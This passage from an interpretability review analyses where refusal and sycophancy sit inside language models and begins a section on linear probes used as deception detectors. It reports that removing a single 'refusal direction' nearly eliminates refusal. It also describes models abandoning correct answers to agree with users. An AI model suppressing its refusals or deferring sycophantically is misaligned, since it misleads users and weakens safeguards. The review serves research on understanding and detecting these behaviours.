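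If every edge made a separate, additive contribution, F and N would be equal. N − F therefore measures how much of the effect requires the circuit and the rest of the model to work together. A large positive difference is common, because it is often easier to break a behaviour than to rebuild it. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) reports this for subject–verb agreement in the small model Pythia-70M. Rebuilding most of the model's performance took up to 100 nodes, mostly dictionary features, but removing only a few eliminated it.

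### Refusal

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu averaged the activations at layer 15 separately over 128 harmful prompts and 128 harmless ones. The refusal direction v is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1. The refusal coordinate of a state h is v·h.

On 64 new harmful prompts, the log odds of refusal averaged 4.943 (equivalent to a probability of about 99 per cent). Removing the coordinate from every prompt token at layer 15 lowered the log odds to −4.064 (about 2 per cent).

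The researchers then looked for the earlier edges that produce this coordinate. For the corrupted run, they used the same harmful prompt but removed the refusal direction from every layer. A circuit of 699 edges, or 0.27 per cent of the 260,956 candidates, was enough to rebuild the coordinate, with 98.8 per cent faithfulness and 93.9 per cent necessity. Every edge in the circuit lies on a complete path from the input to the coordinate.

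A separate experiment tested whether the coordinate accounts for refusal itself. It used the 3,000 highest-scoring edges, which do not have to form complete paths. Removing them lowered the log odds of refusal from 4.943 to −9.734, while removing random sets of the same size left the log odds between 4.55 and 4.70. The researchers then restored only the refusal coordinate at layer 15 to its clean value, and the log odds rose to 4.099. The share of the loss recovered is

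(4.099 + 9.734) / (4.943 + 9.734) = 0.942,

or 94.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 90.7 to 97.6. Restoring the whole state at layer 15 recovered all of it.

This is strong evidence of concentration, since the coordinate is only one of 3,584 dimensions. But the choice of corrupted run favours the result. The clean and corrupted runs differ only because the researchers removed the refusal direction, so restoring its coordinate should undo most of the damage. A harder test would take the corrupted values from a similar but harmless prompt, because the two runs could then differ in other ways that matter for refusal. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu acknowledge that their circuit shows how the model recovers the coordinate after this intervention, not how it forms the coordinate from a harmful prompt.

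They also compared two ways of finding a circuit from input to refusal. One searched separately before and after layer 15, and the other searched the entire model at once. With 10,699 edges each, the two-stage circuit had a faithfulness of 85.6 per cent and the direct one 71.1 per cent. The direct search needed 21,605 edges to find a connected circuit that was as faithful as the two-stage one. Layer 15 is therefore a useful place to divide the computation, but the two-stage circuit passes on the whole state at that layer, so its higher faithfulness doesn't show that one coordinate is enough.

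### Sycophancy

For sycophancy, the researchers gave the model each question under two instructions, one encouraging sycophancy and the other discouraging it. They computed a prompt direction from the final prompt token at layer 15 and a response direction from the average over response tokens at layer 20. GPT-4.1-mini rated how sycophantic each answer was from 0 to 100.

Steering against the prompt direction closed 54.5 per cent of the gap in ratings between the two instructions. Steering against the response direction closed 21.0 per cent, and doing both closed 74.9 per cent. Each intervention moved its coordinate by twice the average difference between the instructions. If the effect is proportional to the size of the change, moving the response coordinate by just the average difference would close only about a tenth of the gap.

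To find the edges that transmit steering, the researchers had to compare steered and unsteered responses, which soon diverge. They used a method from *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) that gives the steered and unsteered models the same partial response and compares their most likely next tokens. The method counts only the positions where those tokens differ.

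A circuit of 2,998 edges transmits almost all of the effect of response steering. Steering lowered the sycophancy rating from 80.2 to 38.7, and the rating was 39.4 when only these edges could transmit the effect. Blocking these edges returned the rating to 80.0. The circuits that carry the effect of the instructions are much larger or less faithful.

| Circuit | Edges | Share of possible edges | Faithfulness | Necessity |
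|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal: rebuild coordinate | 699 | 0.27% | 98.8% | 93.9% |
| Refusal: transmit steering | 8,000 | 4.1% | 87.1% | 99.7% |
| Sycophancy: transmit response steering | 2,998 | 4.3% | 91.6% | 99.7% |
| Sycophancy: rebuild prompt coordinate | 16,451 | 6.3% | 101.3% | 87.4% |
| Sycophancy: rebuild response coordinate | 14,656 | 3.1% | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| Sycophancy: instructions to answer | 9,776 | 1.0% | 16.9% | 101.1% |
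| Sycophancy: instructions to answer, larger circuit | 99,979 | 10.7% | 76.8% | 100.2% |

The shares in the last two rows assume that the whole model has about 936,000 edges, counted the same way as in the other rows. For these two circuits, the clean run uses the sycophantic instruction, the corrupted run uses the other instruction, and neither is steered.

The 9,776-edge circuit is necessary but far from sufficient. Keeping clean values only in the circuit produces 16.9 per cent of the effect, and keeping them only in the rest of the model produces −1.1 per cent. The remaining 84.2 per cent appears only when both keep their clean values. In the constructed model, the small contributions of 400 features added up, so removing features that supplied 17 per cent of the effect would remove 17 per cent of it. Removing this circuit eliminates the whole effect, so its edges must work in combination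 with many others.

Ratings of the model's answers show the same pattern. Keeping only the 9,776 edges lowered the rating from the intact model's 82.0 to 27.4, and removing them lowered it to 20.4. The 99,979-edge circuit scored 75.1, close to the intact model's 80.5. The researchers did not compare these circuits with random ones of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the damage comes from removing these particular edges.

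A much smaller set of edges also had a large effect. Removing the 50 highest-scoring edges for the contrast between instructions lowered the rating from 80.2 to 45.9, while removing 50 random edges lowered it only to 72.0. But the top 50 rebuilt only 8.7 per cent of the difference in the response coordinate. An auditor could remove them to weaken sycophancy, but could not claim to have found the computation that produces it.

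### Replacing part of a state

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu also tested the response direction without using circuits. They ran the model with the sycophantic instruction, giving the state h₊, and with the other instruction, giving h₋. They then replaced only the response coordinate:

h₊ → h₊ + v[v·(h₋ − h₊)].

They did this at every response token at layer 20. In a second test they replaced everything except that coordinate, and in a third they replaced the whole state. Each question had a stored sycophantic answer and a stored normal one, and they measured the model's preference as the average log probability per token of the sycophantic answer minus that of the normal one. The preference was 0.251 with the sycophantic instruction and −0.146 with the other instruction, so the total effect was the difference, 0.397.

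| Part of the layer-20 state replaced | Share of total effect removed |
|---|---|
| Response coordinate | 29.73% |
| Everything except that coordinate | 48.51% |
| Whole state | 80.80% |

Replacing the whole state removes less than 100 per cent of the effect because the test leaves the prompt tokens unchanged, and later layers can still read the sycophantic instruction from them. Tanyel and Ayvaz call an incomplete set of positions like this a partial cut. Replacing every position in a layer always reproduces the total effect, but replacing only some of them may produce less or more. In Pythia-410m, patching two words of a film review produced about 120 per cent of the total effect.

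The shares for the two parts add up to 78.24 per cent, which is 2.56 points below 80.80. Each partial replacement leaves the other part at its original value, so neither measures the effect of changing both together. The effects of perpendicular parts add up exactly only if the rest of the model responds linearly. The gap is small, so interactions between the two parts matter little in this test.

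Replacing the coordinate along the response direction has only 37 per cent of the effect of replacing the whole state, so that direction alone doesn't fully explain sycophancy. Still, 37 per cent is a large share for one dimension out of 3,584. The rest of the effect may lie along one more direction or be spread over thousands. Researchers could find out by replacing a growing set of directions and measuring how quickly the effect approaches 80.80 per cent.

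The 29.73 per cent for sycophancy is not directly comparable with the 94.2 per cent for refusal. The refusal test measures recovery after the researchers removed the refusal direction, while the sycophancy test uses the difference that two instructions naturally produce. A fair comparison would replace the refusal coordinate in a harmful prompt with its value from a matched harmless prompt.

Replacing a model's whole state at one layer can show that the state controls a decision without explaining much about how the model reached it. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), patching the whole state at layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could both induce and suppress agreement with a user's opinion. This explains little because layer 27 is at or near the end of the model, where the state already contains most of the answer.

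### Transmitting steering and producing behaviour

A circuit can transmit an intervention perfectly without playing any part in the model's normal behaviour. In the unmodified three-unit network described earlier, the second unit always holds 0, so its edge to the output, which has a weight of 2, contributes nothing. If an experimenter raises that unit by 1, the output rises by 2. The edge transmits the whole change, so its faithfulness and necessity are both 100 per cent.

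The sycophancy circuit is a less extreme case. The response coordinate changes with the instruction, and replacing it removes part of the instruction's effect, so the 2,998 edges probably carry some of the model's natural sycophancy. But most of the effect depends on other parts of the state.

Different interventions can also pass through the same edges. Cheng and colleagues studied refusal steering in three other models and found that 8 to 11 per cent of the edges recovered 85 per cent of its effect. In two of the models, they compared steering vectors made by three different methods. The vectors had cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42, yet their circuits overlapped by about 90 per cent or more, and the circuit found for one vector also worked for the others. Finding the circuit therefore doesn't show which of these directions, if any, the model uses when it isn't steered.

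The effect of steering also depends on the size of the intervention. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested steering vectors for changing verbs to the past tense in Qwen and for translating English into Spanish in Llama. The effective vectors were, respectively, 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural change in activations. Steering by a natural amount did little, as did replacing the state at the steered layer with one from a prompt that correctly demonstrated the task.

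They also describe an edit that does change the information the model computes with. They trained a model to track the state of a puzzle and write it down after every move, then edited the internal representation of one written state without changing the text. In two versions of the puzzle, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80 and 91 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent after random edits. When they changed the next move, the result changed accordingly. This is much better evidence than a changed answer alone, because the model had to use the edited value in a further calculation. A comparable test for sycophancy would need a later step whose correct result depends on how sycophantic the model's state is, and no such step is obvious.

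### Illusions in subspace patching

Patching along one direction can activate a path that the model doesn't normally use, as in the three-unit network. Makelov and colleagues call a direction like the first unit's "disconnected", because it can't affect the output, and a direction like the second unit's "dormant".

Blocks of neurons have many disconnected directions, which have no effect on the block's output. In GPT-2 Small, each block has 3,072 neurons but passes on only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions are disconnected. To detect an illusion, Makelov and colleagues remove the disconnected part of a learned direction and patch again. For the GPT-2 direction described earlier, which was learned in one such block, the effect fell from 46.7 to 13.5 per cent. For a direction in the residual stream, it fell only from 140.7 to 127.5 per cent, close to the 123.6 per cent from patching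 the whole state. They argue that the residual stream is less prone to illusions because everything the model has computed at that token passes through it.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this test can reject a direction the model uses. In the three-unit network, the third unit carries the input to the output. But raising the third unit by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so part of the third unit's direction counts as disconnected. Removing that part eliminates 80 per cent of the patch's effect. Wu and colleagues regard the supposed illusions as facts about how networks represent information.

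Tanyel and Ayvaz show that a patch can have too large an effect even without a separate dormant mechanism. Suppose two prompts produce states that differ by (1, 0), and the output is the sum of the two coordinates. Patching the whole state changes the output by 1. Patching along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) changes it by 1.207, because it also moves the second coordinate, which is the same for both prompts, by 0.354.

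Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu's directions are less exposed to this problem because, like those of Karvonen and Marks, they are differences between averages and were not trained to have a large effect. Replacing each coordinate also had a smaller effect than replacing the whole state. But that comparison does not cover the steering experiments, in which the researchers chose the size of the change.

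### Circuits that are not unique

The number of edges in a circuit is only an upper limit on how many a behaviour needs. A faithful circuit of 699 edges shows that 699 are enough to rebuild the refusal coordinate. The 99,979-edge circuit doesn't show that sycophancy needs close to that many, because EAP-IG may have missed a smaller one. So the evidence that refusal is compact is stronger than the evidence that sycophancy is broad.

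Even a small, faithful circuit may be one of many. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of GPT-2 for different circuits that could choose the right name in sentences about Mary and John. Two of them, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, were right every time but shared only 96 edges. Removing the first lowered accuracy to 46 per cent, even though more than nine-tenths of the second was still in place. A large drop in accuracy after removing a circuit therefore doesn't rule out a largely different circuit that performs the same task.

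Circuits with different edges may also perform the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for a copying task, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. The circuits looked different, but edges found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. A difference in edges therefore doesn't by itself show that two behaviours have different mechanisms.

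The sycophancy circuits might be broad partly because each combines different circuits for different kinds of prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that EAP-IG selects different edges when the sample of prompts changes, and that rephrasing a prompt can activate a different circuit. For verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, two groups of sentence templates had circuits with almost no edges in common. If a model uses different edges to flatter users who ask for feedback and users who state an opinion, a single circuit for both would have to include both sets. Extracting a separate circuit for each type of prompt would show whether the individual circuits are also broad.

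Faithfulness scores also depend on the details of the test. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices researchers make when removing parts of a model, including which values to substitute and at which tokens. The most important choice in this comparison is the corrupted run. Removing a direction from every layer, replacing one coordinate and changing an instruction are very different interventions, so the edge counts for refusal and sycophancy do not measure their relative complexity.

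### One model and an automated judge

The comparison covers one model and one set of prompts for each behaviour. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that refusal steering is commonly transmitted compactly, but they don't address how models form the refusal coordinate or whether sycophancy is more spread out than refusal in other models.

The sycophancy ratings come from a single automated judge, with no human ratings to check them. The judge could also give a garbled answer from a damaged model a low sycophancy rating, so the researchers had it rate coherence separately. These concerns apply to the steering results and the ratings of answers from each circuit, but not to the faithfulness scores or the state-replacement test, which use the model's own probabilities.

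A more basic limitation is that the researchers told the model to be sycophantic. The circuits for the natural contrast may therefore include edges for following instructions in general, which would make sycophancy look broader than it is. A model that defers to users without being told to might rely on different edges. To study that kind of deference, researchers would keep the instruction the same and change only the user's stated opinion.

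## Whether a few attention heads carry sycophancy

When a user's words make a model defer to them, information has to travel from the tokens that express the user's view to the token where the model answers. Only attention heads move information between tokens, so they are a natural place to look for the cause. Researchers disagree about how many heads carry the effect, and about whether it makes sense to look for a small set at all.

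### What an attention head does

At each token, an attention head assigns weights to that token and every earlier one, and the weights sum to 1. The head uses them to take a weighted average of one vector per token, multiplies the average by a fixed matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. If a user writes "I believe the answer is (B)" and a head at the final token gives "B" a weight of 0.7, most of what the head adds comes from the user's suggestion. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers, and Gemma-2-9B has 672.

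A user's words can change which tokens an attention head attends to or what information it copies from them. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) tests these effects separately in heads that strongly influence a model's choice of answer. It transfers only the attention weights from an ordinary run into a run with a persuasive prompt, leaving the vectors that the heads copy unchanged. It concludes that the heads copy whichever option they attend to, and that persuasion works mainly by changing what they attend to.

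### Four studies of sycophancy

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sparse set of heads carries the sycophancy signal. *When Truth Is Overridden* places sycophancy in the late layers but does not separate the heads. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) divides sycophancy into three modes and finds dedicated heads for only one. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) finds a few early heads that carry a stated opinion, and mostly different heads that carry doubt alone.

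| Study | Models analysed | What counts as sycophancy | Runs compared | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genadi and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B | Dropping a correct answer after "are you sure?" | The model gives in or holds firm | Steer selected heads |
| *When Truth Is Overridden* | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | Choosing the wrong answer that the user states | With and without the opinion | Replace a whole late-layer state |
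| Jain and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | Giving way to social pressure while playing an agreeable character | Different characters in the same situation | Remove heads singly and in groups |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B | Replacing a correct answer with the wrong one that the user states | With and without the opinion, and with answer labels swapped | Patch or remove heads |

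### From a stated opinion to an answer

The two studies of stated opinions both use Llama-3.1-8B and questions from MMLU. Their results are compatible, and differ mainly because one study intervened much later in the model than the other.

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, copying Llama's layer-32 state from a prompt without an opinion into one with an opinion reduced sycophancy by 36 per cent. The reverse swap raised it to 47 per cent, close to the 46 to 49 per cent rate at which Llama agreed with users who stated an opinion and described their own expertise. Like the Qwen swap described earlier, these swaps were made at the end of the model. They explain little because the result would be the same whether a few heads or hundreds had carried the opinion.

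Chen and colleagues looked for an earlier step. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly without a user opinion but got wrong when the user endorsed a wrong option. They then replaced the final token's state, one layer at a time, with its state from the prompt without an opinion. In Llama, this began to restore the correct answer around layer 12.

They also swapped answer labels to separate the effect of the opinion from the ordinary process of finding an answer. If helium moves from (D) to (B), the model should switch to (B) without anyone expressing an opinion. In this comparison, patching had almost no effect before layer 17, so the opinion reaches the final token several layers before the model retrieves its answer.

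Patching individual heads showed the same division. Among heads after layer 16, effects in the two comparisons correlated at 0.85, so these heads seem to retrieve answers in general. Among earlier heads, the correlation was 0.26. Chen and colleagues called the strongest of these earlier heads "opinion heads" and patched them together, adding one at a time.

| Model | Heads in model | Opinion heads patched | Sycophancy remaining |
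|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 4 | 13.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 1,024 | 10 | 18.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 672 | 10 | 23.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 672 | 20 | 13.1% |

Sycophancy starts at 100 per cent because of how the researchers chose the questions. The effect is very concentrated in Llama and somewhat less so in the other two models.

These figures don't measure the share of the opinion's effect that the heads carry. Suppose the right answer's logit is 3 higher than the wrong answer's without the opinion and 1 lower with it. The opinion has shifted the difference by 4 logits, but undoing slightly more than 1 is enough to restore the right answer. Undoing the contribution of heads that carry 30 per cent of the shift, or 1.2 logits, would therefore eliminate sycophancy on this question.

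The share of the shift that each head undoes is a better measure. In a version of the experiment that stated the wrong answer as a bare fact, Llama's ten strongest early heads undid an average of 11.6 per cent each. If these effects are additive, ten heads could account for the whole shift. Choosing the ten highest scores inflates the estimate, but there is still good evidence that the shift is concentrated in a few of Llama's heads.

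The opinion heads seem to carry a pointer to the user's choice instead of the answer itself. When Chen and colleagues copied the heads' output into an unrelated question, the probability of the first question's wrong answer rose only about a fifth as much as when they copied a retrieval head's output. Seven of the top ten opinion heads were already among the top ten in the base version of Llama, before it was trained as an assistant, although their effects were less than half as large there.

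### How the comparison determines which heads stand out

Two searches for "sycophancy heads" can find heads with opposite roles. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) compared prompts where the user states a wrong opinion with prompts where the user states a correct one, and kept the heads that responded most both to this difference and to the difference between true and false statements. These heads help the model resist the user, since zeroing them in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28 to 81 per cent while accuracy on factual statements barely changed.

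Chen and colleagues object that this comparison probably finds heads that track truth. Both prompts contain an opinion, so a head that carries the user's opinion may behave much the same way in both. The two studies don't contradict each other, because a model can have some heads that detect the user's error and others that pass on the user's view. Both studies included a version of Llama-3.1-8B, so comparing their lists of heads would show whether any head does both.

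Genadi and colleagues also held the user's words constant. They trained a linear probe on each head to distinguish dialogues in which the model gave in from those in which it held firm after the same expression of doubt. A head that represents the doubt equally well in both kinds of dialogue would get a low score, even if removing it stopped the model from ever giving in. A head could also get a high score by picking up the wording of the model's reply, since a model that gives in often begins by apologising. The sparse pattern depends partly on the type of probe, because a nonlinear one found a strong signal in more heads.

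Jain and colleagues compared a model's responses to 948 situations when it played someone who values harmony ("passive affiliative"), seeks approval ("strategic ingratiation") or fears conflict ("defensive conflict-avoidant"), or a neutral person. Linear probes identified the character perfectly from layer 14 onwards, but they could do this by detecting traces of the character description in the prompt. When the researchers removed the descriptions and relied on the situation to induce each mode of sycophancy, probes still separated the three modes with 96.7 per cent accuracy at layer 18. This shows that the model encodes differences between the situations. However, the researchers used prompts with character descriptions when they removed attention heads, so the heads they found may serve role-play as well as sycophancy.

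### What steering and removal measure

Steering the heads that Genadi and colleagues selected lowered the rate at which Llama-3.2-3B abandoned correct answers from 51.7 to 25.0 per cent. Steering the same kind of activations in random directions lowered it only to 42.7 per cent. For Gemma-3-4B, the rate fell from 40.7 to 34.4 per cent, while random directions raised it to 45.1 per cent. The percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, in which case Gemma abandoned 35 of 86 initially correct answers before steering and 31 of 90 after it. A difference that small could easily be chance, but the Llama result is much stronger.

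Steering along random directions tests only whether the direction matters. Testing whether the choice of heads matters would require steering the same number of randomly chosen heads, each along the direction its own probe had learned. Without this comparison, the result shows that sycophancy can be steered through the selected heads, but not how much of it they normally carry.

Steering the heads worked better than steering the residual stream, which left Llama's rate at 44.2 per cent, but this doesn't show that the signal is confined to heads. In Llama, adding a fixed vector to a head's output is equivalent to adding one to the residual stream at the same layer. Steering several heads therefore amounts to choosing particular residual-stream directions and layers, and that choice worked better than the others the researchers tried.

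Jain and colleagues removed heads, but measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities instead of how often the model gave in to the user. They tested 96 heads in six layers. For 26 of them, removal disrupted the passive affiliative mode of sycophancy at least 1.5 times as much as the average for the other two modes, strategic ingratiation and conflict avoidance. No head met the same standard for either of those two.

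This tests selectivity, which is different from concentration. If four heads carried all three modes completely, none would be selective. The passive affiliative mode may also be easier to disrupt, because all six layer-22 heads for which the study gives detailed figures affected it most, including one that the researchers consider general.

Removing the top ten heads together produced only 1.6 to 4.4 per cent of the disruption associated with a full layer. Jain and colleagues take this as evidence of distributed processing. But disrupting a full layer also damages other abilities, such as grammar and the model's representation of the situation, so ten heads could carry most of the sycophantic behaviour and still account for a small part of the total damage. Dividing the heads' effect by the difference between the sycophantic and neutral characters' responses would be more informative.

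The paper's evidence that some heads work together is also weaker than it looks. Removing heads 3 and 9 of layer 22 together disrupted the passive affiliative mode 1.74 times as much as the sum of their separate effects. But the paper measures disruption by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows roughly with the square of a small change in the probabilities. If two heads independently pushed the probabilities the same way by the same small amount, removing both would produce four times the divergence of removing one, or twice the sum of their separate effects. A ratio of 1.74 therefore doesn't require any interaction between the heads.

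### Several mechanisms under one label

Even with the same model and method, the definition of sycophancy affects which heads a search finds. Chen and colleagues repeated their head search in Llama with free-form questions, with an opinion given in a second turn, and with a description such as "the lightest and most abundant element" in place of the answer's name. In each case, eight of the ten strongest early heads were the same as in the original search. When the user expressed doubt without proposing an answer, only four were the same, and the correlation between the heads' effects fell to 0.27.

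Four shared heads are still far more than chance would produce, since two random sets of ten from Llama's 544 early heads would share 0.18 heads on average. But several of the heads that appear only under bare doubt encode the model's original, correct answer. Chen and colleagues suggest that these heads suppress it. Genadi and colleagues studied sycophancy under bare doubt, so there is no reason to expect their heads to match those for a stated opinion.

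*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports that sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise are functionally independent. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) notes that previous studies had not divided sycophantic agreement into subtypes.

Pooling several concentrated mechanisms under one label can make them look diffuse. Suppose a model has ten forms of sycophancy, each carried equally by its own four heads. If an auditor tests one form, removing its four heads eliminates the effect. If the auditor instead mixes equal numbers of prompts from all ten forms, 40 heads each carry 2.5 per cent of the average effect, and removing the same four heads reduces it by only 10 per cent. The auditor would see the same results if every prompt relied slightly on all 40 heads.

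Pooling can also hide a head's effect completely. Chen and colleagues found heads that reduce sycophancy when the user names an answer but increase it when the user only expresses doubt. If such a head lowers sycophancy by 10 points in one case and raises it by 10 in the other, its average effect across the two cases is zero.

Small changes in format can affect how concentrated a mechanism appears. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, gave Pythia-410M sequences of two symbols and measured how the count of each symbol shifted the model's preference between two words. Removing one head eliminated 91 per cent of the effect when one symbol always came first, but removing twelve heads eliminated only 66 per cent when the order was reversed.

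Minor differences in framing may also explain why two studies disagree about the effect of expertise. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, a user's claimed expertise changed sycophancy by at most 4.4 points in any model. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, found that models deferred more to sources with more authority. Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B, but the first used academic questions and had users describe themselves, while the second used medical questions and attributed wrong hints to people of varying expertise. A head that responds to authority might therefore appear in only one of the studies.

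### Picking the best heads out of a thousand

Selecting the heads with the largest measured effects can produce the opposite mistake, making a diffuse effect look concentrated. Suppose 1,000 heads each carry 0.1 per cent of an effect, and a researcher measures each head on 100 questions. If a head's measured share varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, its average has a standard error of 1 point, ten times the true share of 0.1 points.

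The ten highest scores will then average about 2.7 per cent, almost all of it noise. Adding them up suggests that 1 per cent of the heads carry 27 per cent of the effect. If the researcher tests the same ten heads on new questions, their combined score will be close to the true effect of 1 per cent.

Noise of this kind can't explain why patching four heads in Llama removed most of the sycophancy on the questions Chen and colleagues studied. The same heads ranked highly with other datasets and phrasings. But the researchers don't describe choosing the heads on one set of questions and testing them on another, so the exact figures may be somewhat too favourable, especially in Mistral and Gemma, where individual heads have smaller effects.

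### Controls that would settle the question

The most basic control is to compare the chosen heads with random sets of the same size from the same layers. Li and colleagues selected eight heads using only prompts made of symbols, then removed them while the model judged which of two claims had more supporting reports. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for matched random sets. Because they chose the heads on one task and tested them on another, selection on noisy scores can't explain the difference. Pandey also matched random heads by the size of their output, since removing a head with large outputs may do more damage regardless of its role.

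A few random sets of heads are not enough to show that the chosen set is exceptional. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) proposes testing whether a circuit outperforms a stated share of random circuits, such as 90 per cent. A circuit that outperforms exactly 90 per cent of random circuits would beat five in a row 59 per cent of the time, but 29 in a row only 4.7 per cent of the time. When researchers choose and test heads on the same questions, they also need to repeat the selection on data with shuffled labels, because a set chosen for its high score otherwise has an advantage over random ones.

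A cumulative ablation curve plots the effect that remains as a researcher removes more heads, starting with the highest-ranked. A concentrated effect drops steeply and then levels off. An effect spread evenly over many heads declines in a straight line, while redundant heads produce a flat stretch followed by a drop. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) describes such curves for heads that respond to the content or the abstract form of a reasoning problem. The procedure removes up to half of all heads and averages five random sets at every step.

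Testing only one or two group sizes can mislead. In Jain and colleagues' passive affiliative mode, removing the top six heads together produced a divergence of 0.006, which alone would suggest that the heads hardly mattered, but removing the top ten produced 0.070.

Each point on the curve has to come from removing the heads together, because adding up the effects of single removals misses heads that compensate for one another. Pandey found that removing the shared heads stopped having the expected effect in models with about 70 billion parameters, although patching the same heads still restored most of the difference between runs. Pandey attributes this to redundancy. Confirming that explanation would require removing more heads until the effect disappeared, and showing that removing the same number of random heads didn't do the same.

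The heads also need testing on forms of sycophancy that were not used to select them. Chen and colleagues ranked the heads again for each new format and compared the lists. A stricter test would keep the original heads, patch them during bare pushback, flattery and role-play, and plot a separate curve for each.

Gemma-2-9B is the best model for this test. Patching ten of its heads removed 77 per cent of the sycophancy that a stated opinion produced, while the top ten heads in the character experiments accounted for less than 5 per cent of a full layer's effect. A researcher could patch the opinion heads in the 948 social situations and count how often the model was still sycophantic. If the sycophancy stopped, the apparent disagreement between the two studies would come mostly from how Jain and colleagues chose and measured their heads. If it continued at the same rate, and patching the heads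 still reduced sycophancy towards stated opinions, the two studies would be describing different behaviours.

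## Probes that detect deception

Genadi and colleagues used linear probes to choose attention heads, but the probes may have responded to the apologetic wording of a reply instead of the decision to give in. The same doubt applies to probes for deception, which developers would like to use as lie detectors. A probe can combine thousands of weak signals into an accurate score, but its accuracy doesn't show what those signals represent or whether the model's answer depends on them.

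### One score from many weak signals

A linear probe converts an activation vector h into a probability that a response is deceptive:

P(deceptive) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The vector w has one weight for each neuron, and b sets the threshold. Logistic regression finds the weights that best predict the labels in a training set. A simpler probe uses the difference between the average activations for deceptive and honest responses, much like the directions that Karvonen and Marks used to remove bias.

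Because the score is a sum, no single neuron has to be informative. In the earlier example, 400 neurons that each differed by 0.2 standard deviations were enough to identify the group 98 per cent of the time. But the weights have to be estimated from data. Suppose the vector also contains 3,600 neurons that don't differ between the groups, and an engineer sets every weight to the measured difference in means. With 100 responses of each kind, noise in the 4,000 weights reduces the accuracy to 79 per cent. With 1,000 of each, the accuracy is 95 per cent. If one neuron carried the whole difference, she could find it with a few examples.

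Researchers often average a probe's scores, or the activations themselves, over all the tokens in a response. This also adds up weak evidence, as long as the deception shows in most of the tokens. One false clause in a long honest answer may barely change the average.

Most studies report a probe's AUROC, which is the probability that it scores a random deceptive response higher than a random honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and below 0.5 the probe tends to score honest responses as more deceptive than deceptive ones.

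### What a high score leaves open

In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography in a small Qwen model perfectly separated lies about science and history from honest answers. However, every lie came from a prompt that invited the model to play a fiction game, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions. The paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the prompt template.

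In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) addressed the concern that a probe might learn a task from its training labels with little help from the model. Their control task gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to memorise the labels. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

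On the older language model ELMo, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2 per cent accuracy and scored 71.2 per cent on the control task. The difference between the two scores, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second.

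*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that accuracy on a control task depends on the model as well as the probe, because accuracy dropped substantially when the probes read from a model with random weights.

Random labels also wouldn't expose the problem in *Rift*. If a researcher shuffled the labels across prompts, a linear probe trained on them would fail on new prompts, so the original probe would appear highly selective even if it had learned only the template. The control has to preserve the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether patching in a state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Position is a possible shortcut because states from early in the chain succeed more often, so one set of control probes can learn only the success rate at each position. The real probes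 beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

*Excess Separability* (2026) adds a second control for properties defined by two sets of prompts. This control is the best classifier built from surface differences between the sets. In *Rift*, a classifier that checked only for the fiction game would score a perfect 1.0.

### Apollo Research's probes

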